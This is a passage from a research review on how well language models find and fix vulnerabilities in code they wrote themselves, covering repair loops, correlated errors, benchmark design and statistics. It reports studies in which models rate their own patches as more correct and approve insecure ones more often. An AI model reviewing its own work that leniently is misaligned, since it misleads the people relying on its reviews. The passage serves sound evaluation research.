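| GPT-4 | 75% | about 70% | about 89% | about 159% |
| Always answers "vulnerable" | 76% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4 was therefore a decent detector, and its main problem was missed flaws rather than false alarms. However, it was told which weakness to look for, while a model reviewing its own code in a normal loop is not.

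For the repair test, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 369 vulnerable programs, along with the type of weakness in each. Each model did worst on the programs it had written. Gong and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and suggest that a model keeps using the coding patterns it learned in training. The table also shows results from a second experiment, in which the two analyzers checked each repair and the model had up to five attempts.

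| Repairing model | Own flaws, one attempt | Other three models' flaws, one attempt | Own flaws, five attempts | The other GPT model's flaws, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28 of 92 (30%) | 95 of 277 (34%) | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | 50 of 91 (55%) | 170 of 278 (61%) | 85.5% | 77.4% |

The evidence for a blind spot is weak. GPT-4's shortfall of six points is about one standard error, a difference that chance often produces, and GPT-3.5's is smaller. Even without a blind spot, each model would do worst on its own code one time in four, so both would about one time in sixteen. With five attempts, GPT-4 did clearly better on its own code than on GPT-3.5's, the opposite of what a blind spot would cause.

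In CoV-Eval, most models also repaired fewer flaws in their own code than in Codex's, probably because of a selection effect. The same effect could explain a small shortfall here.

### Loops in which an analyzer finds the flaws

Gong and colleagues used analyzers in their five-attempt loop because they did not trust the models to find flaws. CodeQL and Bandit scan each program, and the model receives the type of any weakness they report and rewrites the program. This repeats until the tools report nothing or the model runs out of attempts. The loop ran on the 67 tasks whose weaknesses CodeQL can detect. On average, the analyzers flagged about 45 programs at the start and about 10 at the end, with most of the improvement in the first two rounds.

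The repair rates of 65.9–85.5% aren't directly comparable with the single-attempt rates, because the 67 tasks involve weaknesses that a standard tool can recognize, and these may be easier to fix. The repair rates do suggest that models fail to fix some flaws even after repeated attempts. After five rounds, 14.5% of the flaws in GPT-4's own code were left, whereas fewer than 2% would have been left if it had fixed 55% of the remaining flaws in each round.

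Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, ran a similar loop on a larger scale. Five open-weight coding models wrote programs for 1,404 requests in eight languages. The requests came from a corrected version of CyberSecEval that leaves out tasks only insecure code could satisfy. ICD, the pattern-matching analyzer, checked each program. The model then received its earlier attempts, the types of weakness ICD had reported, and an instruction to revise its latest attempt.

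The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 76.7% after one round, 78.4% after two and 79.4% after three. The three rounds reduced the number of insecure programs by about 30%. The reduction was largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at 43%, and only 13% for OpenCoder-8B. Datta and colleagues present this as models reflecting on their own code, but ICD found the flaws, so the experiment measures how well models repair flaws, not how well they find them.

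ICD also scored the results, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. It was poor at telling vulnerable programs from secure ones in the CyberNative test, so a rewrite can pass its checks without making the program safer. Datta and colleagues also counted any answer that was not a complete program as insecure, so some of the repairs may only have completed the program.

The experiment does measure how often revision makes secure code insecure, which most studies of loops leave out. The models also revised their secure programs, and in any round at most about 2% of all programs went from secure to insecure. But the models could see that ICD had found nothing wrong with those programs, so they had little reason to change them, whereas a false alarm would have given them one. Livshits describes a study in which GPT-4o, when asked to fix bugs in C programs it had written, frequently introduced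 new vulnerabilities into safe code.

### Hints before writing and feedback afterwards

A model can also apply its knowledge of security before it writes any code. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* compares this approach with repair, using eight models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of Python tasks. Each model first listed five weaknesses that the task might invite, then wrote the code with that list in the prompt as hints. For the repairs, the model received CodeQL's report on its finished program. In a variation of the repair method, it first explained the report in its own words.

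The table gives the share of programs that contained the specific weakness the task was meant to provoke, according to CodeQL.

| Tasks | Model | No help | Own hints before writing | CodeQL's report afterwards | Report with own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| SecCodePLT | Average of the other seven | 7.5% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| SecurityEval | GPT-4o | 25.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 9.9% |
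| SecurityEval | Average of the other seven | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CyberSecEval | GPT-4o | 17.1% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| CyberSecEval | Average of the other seven | 17.7% | 17.0% | 12.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-4o's own hints worked much better than repair on SecCodePLT and about as well elsewhere, even though the hints came from the model alone and the repairs relied on reports from the same tool that scored them. On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o's list of weaknesses included the right one for 71% of the tasks, and on those tasks the hints cut the flaw rate from 14.0% to 0.4%.

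The hints did less to prevent weaknesses other than the one each task was meant to provoke. With hints, CodeQL still found a flaw in 12.5% of GPT-4o's SecCodePLT programs, down from 18.0%, so about 10% had only an unintended flaw, compared with 3% before. The hints may have caused some of these flaws, or they may already have been there alongside the intended one.

The other seven models gained little from their own hints. On SecurityEval, explaining CodeQL's report to themselves removed nearly all the benefit of receiving it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the intended flaw in 24.0% of its programs without help, 19.0% after receiving the report, and 27.1% when it explained the report first. A correct diagnosis can thus lead to a worse program than no review if the model misinterprets it.

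Even an exact report doesn't guarantee a repair. In one example, a model had to extract an archive into a folder, and CodeQL correctly reported that a file in the archive could end up outside it. The model's fix included this line:

```python
member.name = os.path.normpath(member.name).lstrip("/")
```

The line tidies each file name and removes any leading slashes, but a file named `../../etc/passwd` passes through unchanged, so the attack still works. When GPT-4o's explanation of the report described the attack and told the model to check the final path of every file, the model added that check. Recall was perfect in both cases, and only the explanation of what to do differed.

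Xu and colleagues tested a self-review loop as an alternative to BRACE. The model writes a draft, reviews it, and notes the suspected weakness and the protection the code needs. In a fresh session, it then receives the task, the draft and its notes, and writes the final program. Xu and colleagues ran the loop with the four smaller open-weight models on the CyberNative tasks in three languages. The fine-tuned judge rated 17.8% of the drafts and 54.9% of the final programs as safe.

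The loop thus removed about 45% of the unsafe programs, close to the 43% in the illustration that used a recall of 79% and a repair success of 55%. On average, it also beat a general instruction to write secure code, which gave 33.9%. BRACE, which warns the model about likely weaknesses before it writes, reached 91.2% and beat the loop in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemma 3 4B in C++, where the loop scored 71.1% and BRACE 57.0%.

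This comparison does not show that warnings beforehand are better than reviews afterwards. In BRACE, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the warnings, while in the loop each small model had to diagnose its own draft. These small models are poor at naming the relevant weakness, so the loop may have done worse because of who made the diagnosis. Having Gemma 4 31B review the drafts would have separated this effect from that of timing. Xu and colleagues also did not try the loop on the commercial models, whose reviews might be better.

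### Whether author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer is less useful if it tends to miss exactly the flaws that the author tends to write. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from the 1980s, which researchers developed for systems that run several separately written versions of a program. Let *b* be the probability that the author writes a flaw on a given task, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks on which a flaw gets past both is

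escapes = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the author and the reviewer struggle with the same tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the model writes a flaw on 22% of them and misses 2% of those flaws. On the hard half, it writes a flaw 90% of the time and misses 40%. Averaged over tasks, the flaw rate is 56% and the miss rate is 21%, and multiplying them gives about 12 escaped flaws per 100 tasks. The actual number is 18, because the model misses flaws more often on the tasks where it writes more of them.

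Recall measured on a model's own flaws, like the 79%, already includes this effect. Using recall measured on other people's code in the loop formula could make a loop look better than it is, because that recall leaves the effect out.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws in the author model's code by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means that the author and reviewer fail independently. He reports no measurements, but earlier experiments allow rough estimates. Data from Dolcetti and colleagues give a ratio of about 0.98. In the study by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly judged 74.4% of its own programs and 74.7% of the other models' programs.

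These figures don't suggest that a model is especially likely to miss its own flaws. But the comparison programs also came from language models, which learn from much of the same public code. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, the ten most frequent weaknesses of each of the eight models together covered only 11 types. Ghanem also cites a study of about 331,000 C programs in which nine models made broadly the same errors. If all models miss the same flaws, comparing one model's code with another's won't reveal it, and the reviewer would need a test on flaws that people wrote.

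Research on ordinary bugs suggests that switching models makes errors only partly independent. Ghanem describes a 2026 experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, though many versions failed on the same inputs. In another experiment, with twelve models and 224 problems, voting among five versions achieved less than half of the improvement expected if errors were independent.

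### Fresh sessions and second models

A model can also review code more leniently when the code appears to be its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models rated patches as more correct and less risky when the patches appeared to be their own, and approved insecure ones more often. The effect on approvals was strongest when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation.

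Unlike a shared blind spot, this kind of leniency depends on the setting rather than on what the model knows. The worst setting is one where a coding assistant writes a function and reviews it in the same conversation. The models in Xu and colleagues' loop were in this setting too, since they reviewed each draft right after writing it and moved to a fresh session only for the rewrite.

Moving the review to a fresh session is an easy precaution, but the gain may be small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reexamines data from an earlier study that found reviewers detect more defects when they can't see the conversation that produced the work. Without one unreliable baseline run, the advantage was only 1.5 percentage points in F1 and not statistically significant. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request, which may explain even that small gain.

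In the same data, a review by a different top-tier model had the highest F1 of any single review, but it was not significantly better than a review by the same model in a fresh session. Reviews by smaller models had no advantage over the original model's review of its own work. One review by the same model plus one by a different model found more defects than two reviews by the same model. These results cover defects in general and may not hold for vulnerabilities.

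The reviewer's detection score also does not measure whether its changes fix the program or introduce new errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has one model solve programming problems and another review the solutions, then measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft. It counts the reviewer's fixes separately from the errors the reviewer introduces. Studies of security loops could do the same by running a functional test and an attack test before and after the review. Gong et al., Datta et al. and Xu et al. did not test whether the rewritten programs still worked.

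### The case against relying on model reviewers

Livshits argues that a loop like this can't make generated code secure, however good the reviewer is. He thinks the most dangerous flaws are rare and triggered only by a long chain of conditions, such as a flaw in an error handler that runs only under heavy load. A reviewer with a limited budget will never reach most of them. An attacker can concentrate on one program for as long as it takes, perhaps with a stronger model that the defender can't use. Next year's models may also find exploitable flaws in code that passes review today.

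An attacker often needs only one flaw, and a program usually has many functions, so a repair loop can make each function safer and still leave the program vulnerable. Suppose an application contains ten risky functions, each vulnerable with a probability of 56%, and a loop lowers this to 32%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the application has no vulnerability rises from almost zero to about 2%. For an even chance of having none, the loop would have to bring the rate for each function below 7%.

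Livshits would instead restrict what a model can write. A fixed rule could require a bounds check on every array access, or require a program to sanitize text before putting it in a web page. He thinks this would suit diffusion models, which produce a whole draft and refine it, because a rule can apply to the complete program. He also notes that most security fixes in a public collection of patches change only one or two lines, so the rules could often work locally.

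Fixed rules are also limited because they stop only the flaws that somebody has written a rule for, and no general rule can determine who may cancel which booking on a booking site. Ghanem makes a similar point about analyzers and formal proofs. They provide an independent check because they don't share a language model's habits, but they can't catch mistakes in the requirements themselves. Livshits recognizes a version of this problem, doubting that developers who accept every change a model suggests will carefully check the specifications that formal verification needs.

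A loop can also be useful without guaranteeing secure code. Removing almost half of the vulnerabilities leaves attackers with fewer to find, and defenders can repeat the review when better models arrive. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, in which automated systems searched real open-source software for planted vulnerabilities without human help. They found 54 of the 63 and patched most of those. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

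People had planted those 63 flaws, so the result doesn't measure how well a system reviews its own code. For self-review, Ghanem recommends checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment, wherever such checks exist. For example, a memory sanitizer stops a running program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, even if the code looks normal. It can catch an overflow that the model missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it, if a test triggers the overflow.

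## How to design a test that measures the gap

A developer who wants to predict what a self-review loop will achieve has to know how often a model flags its own vulnerable programs and how often it flags its own secure ones. Few studies have measured both rates with a reliable oracle. Researchers also use "the gap" for three different quantities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

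### Three quantities called the gap

The score difference subtracts a generation score from a detection score:

score difference = D(A) − S(B)

D(A) is the model's detection score on test set A, and S(B) is the share of programs it writes securely for the tasks in test set B. A large difference between the scores shows only that the model did better on one test than on the other. Han and colleagues ran the same six models on two benchmarks and found that 13.2–35.6% of working programs were insecure on CWEval, compared with 42.6–61.3% on SecCodeBench. Measuring S on SecCodeBench instead of CWEval would therefore widen the score difference by 25 to 35 points for each model. Using the same tasks for both scores removes the effect of task choice, but the two scales still differ because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no detection questions right, while writing code has no such baseline.

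The caught-flaw rate is the share of tasks on which a model writes a vulnerable program and then flags it:

caught-flaw rate = (v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_N f_N) / N

For task *i*, *v* is 1 if the model's program works but is vulnerable, and *f* is 1 if the same model flags that program on review. Each is 0 otherwise. Tasks where both are 1 are closest to what most people mean by the gap, and they support the claim that a model writes code it will later call vulnerable. To conclude that the model recognized the flaw, we also need to know how often it flags secure code.

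The reminder gain is the rise in secure output when the prompt mentions security:

reminder gain = S(reminder) − S(default)

Here S is the share of programs that are both secure and working on one set of tasks, and the gain is the change in S when the prompt includes a security reminder. If the reminder names no particular flaw, a positive gain supports the claim that the model could already write the secure version and did not. The test involves no code review, so the gain is not evidence about whether the model can detect flaws. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in *CWEVAL*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, by adding one sentence asking for secure code. It was 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and −2.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's share of working programs, secure or not, also fell, from 71.8% to 65.8%. These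 are 2024 models, so the figures do not describe current ones.

If a model wrote secure code whenever the prompt mentioned security but answered "vulnerable" to every review question, it would have a large reminder gain and a high caught-flaw rate. Only the reminder gain would be informative, because the model would call secure code vulnerable too.

### One hundred programs and their reviews

Suppose a model writes one working program for each of 100 tasks and then reviews all of them in fresh sessions.

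| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Secure | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The caught-flaw rate is 45% and recall is 75%, which sounds like a model that usually knows better. But the model flagged 65% of everything. A reviewer that picked 65 programs at random would catch 65% of the 60 vulnerable ones, or 39. The model caught 45, so only 6 catches reflect an ability to tell vulnerable programs from secure ones. In general:

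extra catches = vulnerable programs flagged − (all flags × vulnerable programs / all programs)

The size of the correction depends on the baseline. The model flags half of its secure programs, and at that rate it would catch 30 of the 60 vulnerable ones, so 15 of its 45 catches are extra instead of 6. Either figure would be zero for a reviewer whose flags have nothing to do with security. Recall and specificity add up to 125%, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way because the test has only 100 programs.

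Neither correction is possible without the 40 secure programs. The 89 programs that Blain and Noiseux returned to their authors included no secure ones. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) also tested detection only on vulnerable functions, and it acknowledges that this makes precision 100% by construction. The F1 scores from CoV-Eval showed that a few secure programs are not enough.

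Even this table has a weakness, because its secure and vulnerable programs belong to different tasks. On the login-token tasks of Santos de Moura and colleagues, 73% of working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% of Python ones. With 100 working programs in each language, a reviewer that flagged all Go code and passed all Python code would catch 73 of the 77 vulnerable programs and flag only 27 of the 123 secure ones. Its recall and specificity would add up to 173%, although it never looked at the signature check.

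### A secure and an insecure version of each task

The test should give the reviewer the secure and insecure versions of the same program in separate sessions. A reviewer that reacts only to the programming language or topic will then give the same answer for both and earn no credit.

CWEval already contains such pairs. In one task, a function receives a web address from a user and must return it only if it lies within a given domain. In simplified form, the two reference solutions differ in one condition:

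```python
# works, but is insecure
if host.endswith("example.com"):
    return target

# works and passes the security test
if host == "example.com" or host.endswith(".example.com"):
    return target
```

Peng and colleagues give each task an insecure solution and a secure one. In a task that checks web addresses, both solutions accept blog.example.com, but only the insecure one accepts attack-example.com, a name anyone could register. The task description never mentions security and avoids words such as "safe", but it does say that the address comes from a user, so a careful programmer could infer the need for a strict check. The researchers run every generated program against ordinary addresses to see whether it works and against hostile ones to see whether it is secure. The insecure solution shows that a working program can contain the flaw, and the secure one shows that a program can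 avoid the flaw and still work.

The tests measure what a program does, regardless of how its code looks. They limit running time to catch denial of service, compile C programs with a memory sanitizer, and check data for damage after an injection attempt. An example from Peng and colleagues shows why this is better than judging code by eye. They present a redirect check as secure code that CodeQL wrongly flags. The check takes the last two parts of the host name and accepts them if they end in "example.com". The benchmark's own attack address, attack-example.com, has only two parts and ends in "example.com", so the check accepts it, and CodeQL was right to flag the code.

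Even the secure reference solution wrongly accepts `attack.com\.example.com`, because Python's parser treats the backslash as part of the host name, while browsers treat it as a slash and go to attack.com. A reviewer that flagged the secure version for this reason would be right, so someone should read a sample of the apparent false alarms.

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when a model reviews the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code. The model can flag only the vulnerable version, only the fixed version, both, or neither. Only the first outcome shows that it can tell them apart. A model can have high recall on single functions and still often fail to do this. In *TREAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 92.9% on single functions but called both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, so it told the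 versions apart in at most 27.6%.

Two other studies suggest why. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) found that detectors tend to over-analyze the protection added to a fixed function and report problems that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to have failed its requirements, so the tendency extends beyond security.

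When a model reviews its own code, a reference solution is a poor secure counterpart to its vulnerable program because someone else wrote it, and the model might react to its style. The model's own secure attempts would be better, but they are rare. For most insecure programs in Rahman and colleagues' data, the other attempts at the same task were also insecure. The practical solution is to make the smallest change to the vulnerable program that lets it pass the security test, then confirm that it still works.

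### McNemar's test on the pairs

Suppose the researchers repair all 60 vulnerable programs from the example and have the model review the repaired versions too. The model again flags 45 of the vulnerable versions, along with 30 of the repaired ones.

| | Flags the repaired version | Passes the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the vulnerable version | 27 | 18 |
| Passes the vulnerable version | 3 | 12 |

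McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the two answers differ. The 39 pairs with identical answers contain no evidence that the model can tell the versions apart. If it couldn't, the other 21 pairs would split like coin flips, with about half in each direction. They split 18 to 3. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2²¹ ≈ 0.0015

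where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 21 flips. So chance is a poor explanation. For larger samples there is a shortcut, (18 − 3)² / (18 + 3) = 10.7, which is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 3.84.

With a third of the data and the same proportions, there would be 20 pairs, and the differing answers would split 6 to 1. This gives p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125, which is not significant. Blain and Noiseux had fewer than 20 programs per model, so even with repaired versions they could have shown discrimination only for models that were very good at it.

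The same paired test works for the reminder gain, by comparing the number of tasks that a model solves securely only with the reminder to the number it solves securely only without it. The test can also compare the model's reviewing and writing scores fairly. This requires recording, for each task, whether the model wrote a secure program and whether it judged both reference solutions correctly. The test then compares the number of tasks where the model judged correctly but wrote a flaw to the number where it wrote secure code but misjudged the pair. A reviewer guessing at random judges a quarter of the pairs correctly, so the comparison also needs to account for that baseline.

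### Samples and tasks

One program per task can mislead, because a model may write the flaw by bad luck and usually avoid it. Several samples per task rule this out. They also make it possible to ask two different questions. CWEval's main score, func-sec@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts both works and is secure. If *b* of *n* samples pass both tests, it equals

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

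where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. With 10 good programs among 100, func-sec@1 is 10%, but func-sec@10 is 67%. The score for one attempt describes a developer who accepts the first answer, which is the situation that the gap is about. The score for many attempts shows whether the model can write a secure program at all.

More samples don't make up for too few tasks, however, because programs for the same task tend to share their flaws. If ρ is the correlation between two programs for the same task, *m* samples for each of *T* tasks are worth about

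T·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent programs. The 57% of variation that the task explained in Rahman and colleagues' data suggests a ρ of roughly 0.57. The 11,900 programs per model that Santos de Moura and colleagues collected, 100 for each CWEval task, are then worth about 207 independent ones, and five samples per task would be worth about 181. It is better to spend the effort on new tasks.

Treating all 11,900 programs as independent would make tiny differences look significant. Santos de Moura and colleagues avoid this by computing results for each task and grouping the observations by task. The same problem affects McNemar's test, which assumes that pairs are independent. Many CWEval tasks are translations of one scenario into several languages, so grouping by scenario would be more cautious.

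### Questions that don't give the answer away

A model that finds SQL injection when asked "does this code allow SQL injection?" may know the rule without being able to notice where it applies. To tell the difference, the test should also ask a neutral question, such as the baseline wording used by Shahriar and colleagues, which asks only whether the code is safe or vulnerable. If the model catches a flaw only when the question names it, the wording helped the model find it, and a self-review loop without that hint would miss the flaw. The test should ask both questions about both versions of the program, because naming a flaw can also cause false alarms. When the question is neutral, a flag should count only if the model identifies the right flaw.

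Two precautions from Rahman and colleagues' SPLASH are also useful here. Removing comments keeps the reviewer from trusting a claim such as "prevent path traversal" without checking the code, and the style review shows how much of the model's reaction is unrelated to security.

A model's judgment of code can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of apparent authorship from that of actual authorship. Ten models rated sets of story ideas that they or another model had selected, with labels that were sometimes false. Regardless of who had made the selection, it scored about 4.9 on a seven-point scale when labeled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labeled "another language model". Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections after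 the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness.

Story ideas are much more a matter of taste than security flaws, so the effect may not carry over. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, the model was more lenient toward patches in its own conversation, most of all when it really had just written them. Merely telling the model that it had written a patch produced hardly any leniency. In a fresh session, the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the patch in the same response in which it wrote it, the AUROC fell to 0.89.

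A sound test varies both who wrote the code, the model or someone else, and who the model is told wrote it. This gives four conditions, each run in fresh sessions. If the stated author alone changes the verdict, the difference between how the model reviews its own code and other code comes partly from courtesy or suspicion toward that author. If only the true author matters, the model may have a blind spot for its own flaws. A fifth condition should leave the code in the conversation where the model wrote it, because many people use coding assistants this way. Using another model's programs here would make the reviewer look better than it is.

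### One program, two tests, several wordings

Measuring security on one set of programs and function on another can make a model look better at both than it is. SafeCoder's developers used separate benchmarks and reported that their fine-tuning method made CodeLlama-7B's code much more secure with no loss of function. Peng and colleagues tested the method on CWEval, which checks both properties on the same programs. Fine-tuning cut the share of programs that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. The model may have learned to avoid security-related operations, which ordinary programming benchmarks rarely require.

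In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, and PromSec repeatedly repairs code and rewrites the prompt. To vary the wording of the requests, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the comments that describe each task. One version turned the comments into informal questions from a novice, and another changed advice such as "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Unit tests then checked whether each program worked and was secure.

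| Method | No flaw found by CodeQL, original wording | Secure and working, original wording | Secure and working, novice's question | Secure and working, reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

These methods run on old models (CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5), so their low rates don't show how current models would perform, but the comparison between columns is still useful. Most of the difference between the CodeQL and unit-test results comes from code that doesn't work, which was 60% of PromSec's output. The audit's headline results instead use a "consensus" score, which is supposed to count a program only if every analyzer, GPT-4o and the unit tests approve it. SafeCoder's consensus score is 10.2%, which is impossible if only 3.0% passed the unit tests, so the unit-test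 figures are the ones to use.

Rewording the requests in a novice's phrasing cut the rate of secure, working code by more than half for all three methods. Part of the drop for SafeCoder and SVEN comes from empty answers. SafeCoder, for example, produced code for 73.4% of the original requests but only 45.7% of the reworded ones. Some rewordings also changed the task. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position* where a comment about constructing a command to get user information becomes a question about running a shell command with Python's subprocess module. They call the two equivalent, but the new wording steers the model toward the risky approach.

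To measure the gap, researchers should write each request in several neutral wordings, check that none suggests a particular solution, and report how much the results vary. If a model's flaws appear under some wordings but not others, they don't show that it lacks the security knowledge. Prompts that reverse security advice, such as a request to disable input validation, belong in a separate experiment, because a model that complies is following an instruction and its code isn't evidence of what it would have written by default.

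### Tasks that the model hasn't seen

If a model has seen a benchmark's solutions in training, it may reproduce the secure program or recognize the insecure one from memory, as coding agents did with public fixes. *Position* warns that several security benchmarks draw on public sources such as GitHub and vulnerability databases, though it doesn't measure the overlap. CWEval has been public since January 2025, and 27 of the 32 models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested have later dates, though that doesn't prove that any of them trained on it.

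Tasks written after the model's training data ends, and kept private, can't have appeared in that data. Running them alongside older tasks on the same types of weakness also helps measure prior exposure, because a model that does much better on the older tasks has probably seen some of them. The two sets must be equally difficult, which takes care to arrange. Rahman and colleagues wrote 16 tasks of their own and tested for visible effects, such as whether hashing the same password twice gives different results, so that any correct solution would pass.

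### What existing benchmarks provide

CWEval covers much of this design. It checks each program for both function and security, keeps security out of its prompts, and supplies a secure and an insecure solution for each task. It has no review questions, but researchers could add them without changing anything else. Its main limits are its size and age. CodeSecEval, the benchmark in the audit, is also public and has 180 Python tasks with the same kind of pairs and tests.

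Rahman and colleagues' experiments come closest to the full design. They combine 899 tasks that have executable tests with reviews of the resulting programs, both secure and insecure, using questions that never name the flaw. The researchers wanted to choose between programs and locate flaws, so they didn't add questions that name the flaw or vary the stated author. Most of the tasks come from public benchmarks.

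A test with 100 new tasks and five programs per task has 500 programs, each with a repaired or deliberately weakened counterpart. Asking two questions about each version under each of two author labels takes 4,000 reviews per model. Rahman and colleagues paid $7.30 per 1,000 programs to have GPT-5.6 Sol review code, and at that price the 4,000 reviews would cost about $30. The human work of writing 100 tasks with reliable tests and checking the 500 counterparts would cost more.
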